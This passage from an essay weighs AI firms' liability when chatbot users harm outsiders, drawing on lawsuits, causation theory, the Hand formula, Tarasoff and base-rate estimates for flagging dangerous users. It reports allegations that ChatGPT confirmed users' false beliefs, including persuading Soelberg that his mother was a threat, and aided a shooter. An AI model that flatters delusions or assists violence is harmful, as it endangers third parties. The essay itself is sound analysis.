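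Those figures are good evidence that the safeguards often worked. They also suggest that OpenAI's software detected many signs of trouble, although something trivial can trigger a refusal and employees may not have seen most of the refusals. None of this has much to do with overtrust. A user can plan a crime without overestimating ChatGPT's reliability, and the allegations reported so far don't depend on the shooter having overestimated it.

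Outsiders also have more trouble than users finding out what happened, because they usually can't read the conversations of the user who harmed them. When British Columbia sued, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On December 3 a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations quoted in the lawsuits sealed, with narrow exceptions such as instructions for making weapons.

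### Whether the user alone is responsible

A firm can object that the user caused the harm. Colin Doyle, a law professor in Los Angeles, says the American legal system generally "disfavors" holding a company responsible for other people's independent actions (LMU). There is a good moral reason for this. If a man poisons his neighbour after reading a chemistry textbook, we blame him, not the publisher.

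In the classic account, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), we usually don't treat someone as the cause of a harm if another person's free, deliberate and informed act later brought it about. But overtrust makes a user less informed, and a delusion can make him less free. McGee didn't intend to hit anybody. Soelberg intended to kill, but if the allegations are true, ChatGPT helped persuade him that his mother was a threat. The objection is strongest when someone has already decided to commit a crime and uses an assistant only as a source of information.

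Even then, the firm may be responsible for its own conduct. If a customer shouts that he is about to stab his brother and a shopkeeper sells him a knife anyway, the shopkeeper can't defend himself by saying that the customer did the stabbing. Blaming the firm also needn't reduce anyone else's blame, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same death. The percentages in *Benavides* had to add up to 100 because the jury was dividing damages.

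### Whether outsiders must accept some risk

Most useful products put strangers at some risk. Cars kill pedestrians, but we don't ban them. An AI assistant might also protect outsiders, for example by talking an angry man out of violence or helping a driver notice a cyclist. If driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes, pedestrians as a group are safer with it.

That is a reason to allow the product, but it doesn't excuse risks that the firm could cheaply remove. Under the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the calculation the user in the worked example made before checking an answer, except that it counts everybody's losses. The automatic check costs 2 and saves the tenants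 4, so the firm should add it.

Hand's test can seem too hard on outsiders when the precaution is expensive. If the check cost 5, the firm could skip it, and the tenants would lose 6 instead of 2 so that other people could have cheaper answers. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that it matters whether people impose similar risks on each other. Drivers endanger other drivers about equally, so they have little to complain about if everyone takes reasonable care. But Fletcher thought that someone who imposes an unusually large risk on people who don't impose a similar risk on her should compensate them for the harm, even if she was careful. The landlord's tenants are in that position because they impose no comparable risk on him. Compensation would let the firm or the landlord continue without leaving the tenants to bear the losses for other people's convenience.

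### What a firm can foresee

A woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged help to the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known his plan and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also relies on the constitutional right to free speech, which the widow says can't shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

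Whether this objection works depends on the remedy. To design a safer product, a firm only needs to foresee a kind of accident. American Motors did not know who would be driving towards Elmore's car, and Tesla had never heard of Benavides, but each could expect that a car out of control would eventually hit somebody. A developer that knows its assistant confirms users' false beliefs can expect some of those beliefs to be about a wife, a mother or a neighbour. It can make the assistant less agreeable without knowing who those people are.

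To call the police, a firm has to identify a particular person, which is much harder. The comparison with psychotherapists comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them well, which no company can say of its chatbot's users.

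Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 1,200 people, is planning serious violence. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would flag 1,080 dangerous users and about 120,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be dangerous. If OpenAI reported everyone flagged, the police would have to visit many harmless people, such as novelists and people who make dark jokes, and frightened users might stop asking for help.

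If trained staff reviewed these users, clearing 99% of the harmless ones and keeping 90% of the dangerous ones, about 1,200 harmless and 970 dangerous users would remain, so nearly half the cases would be real. A firm could not then fairly say the danger was too remote to foresee. It might still reasonably decide that a particular threat was too vague to report, but it should base that decision on the danger to people outside the conversation, and staff whose job is to protect the company's reputation should have no part in it.
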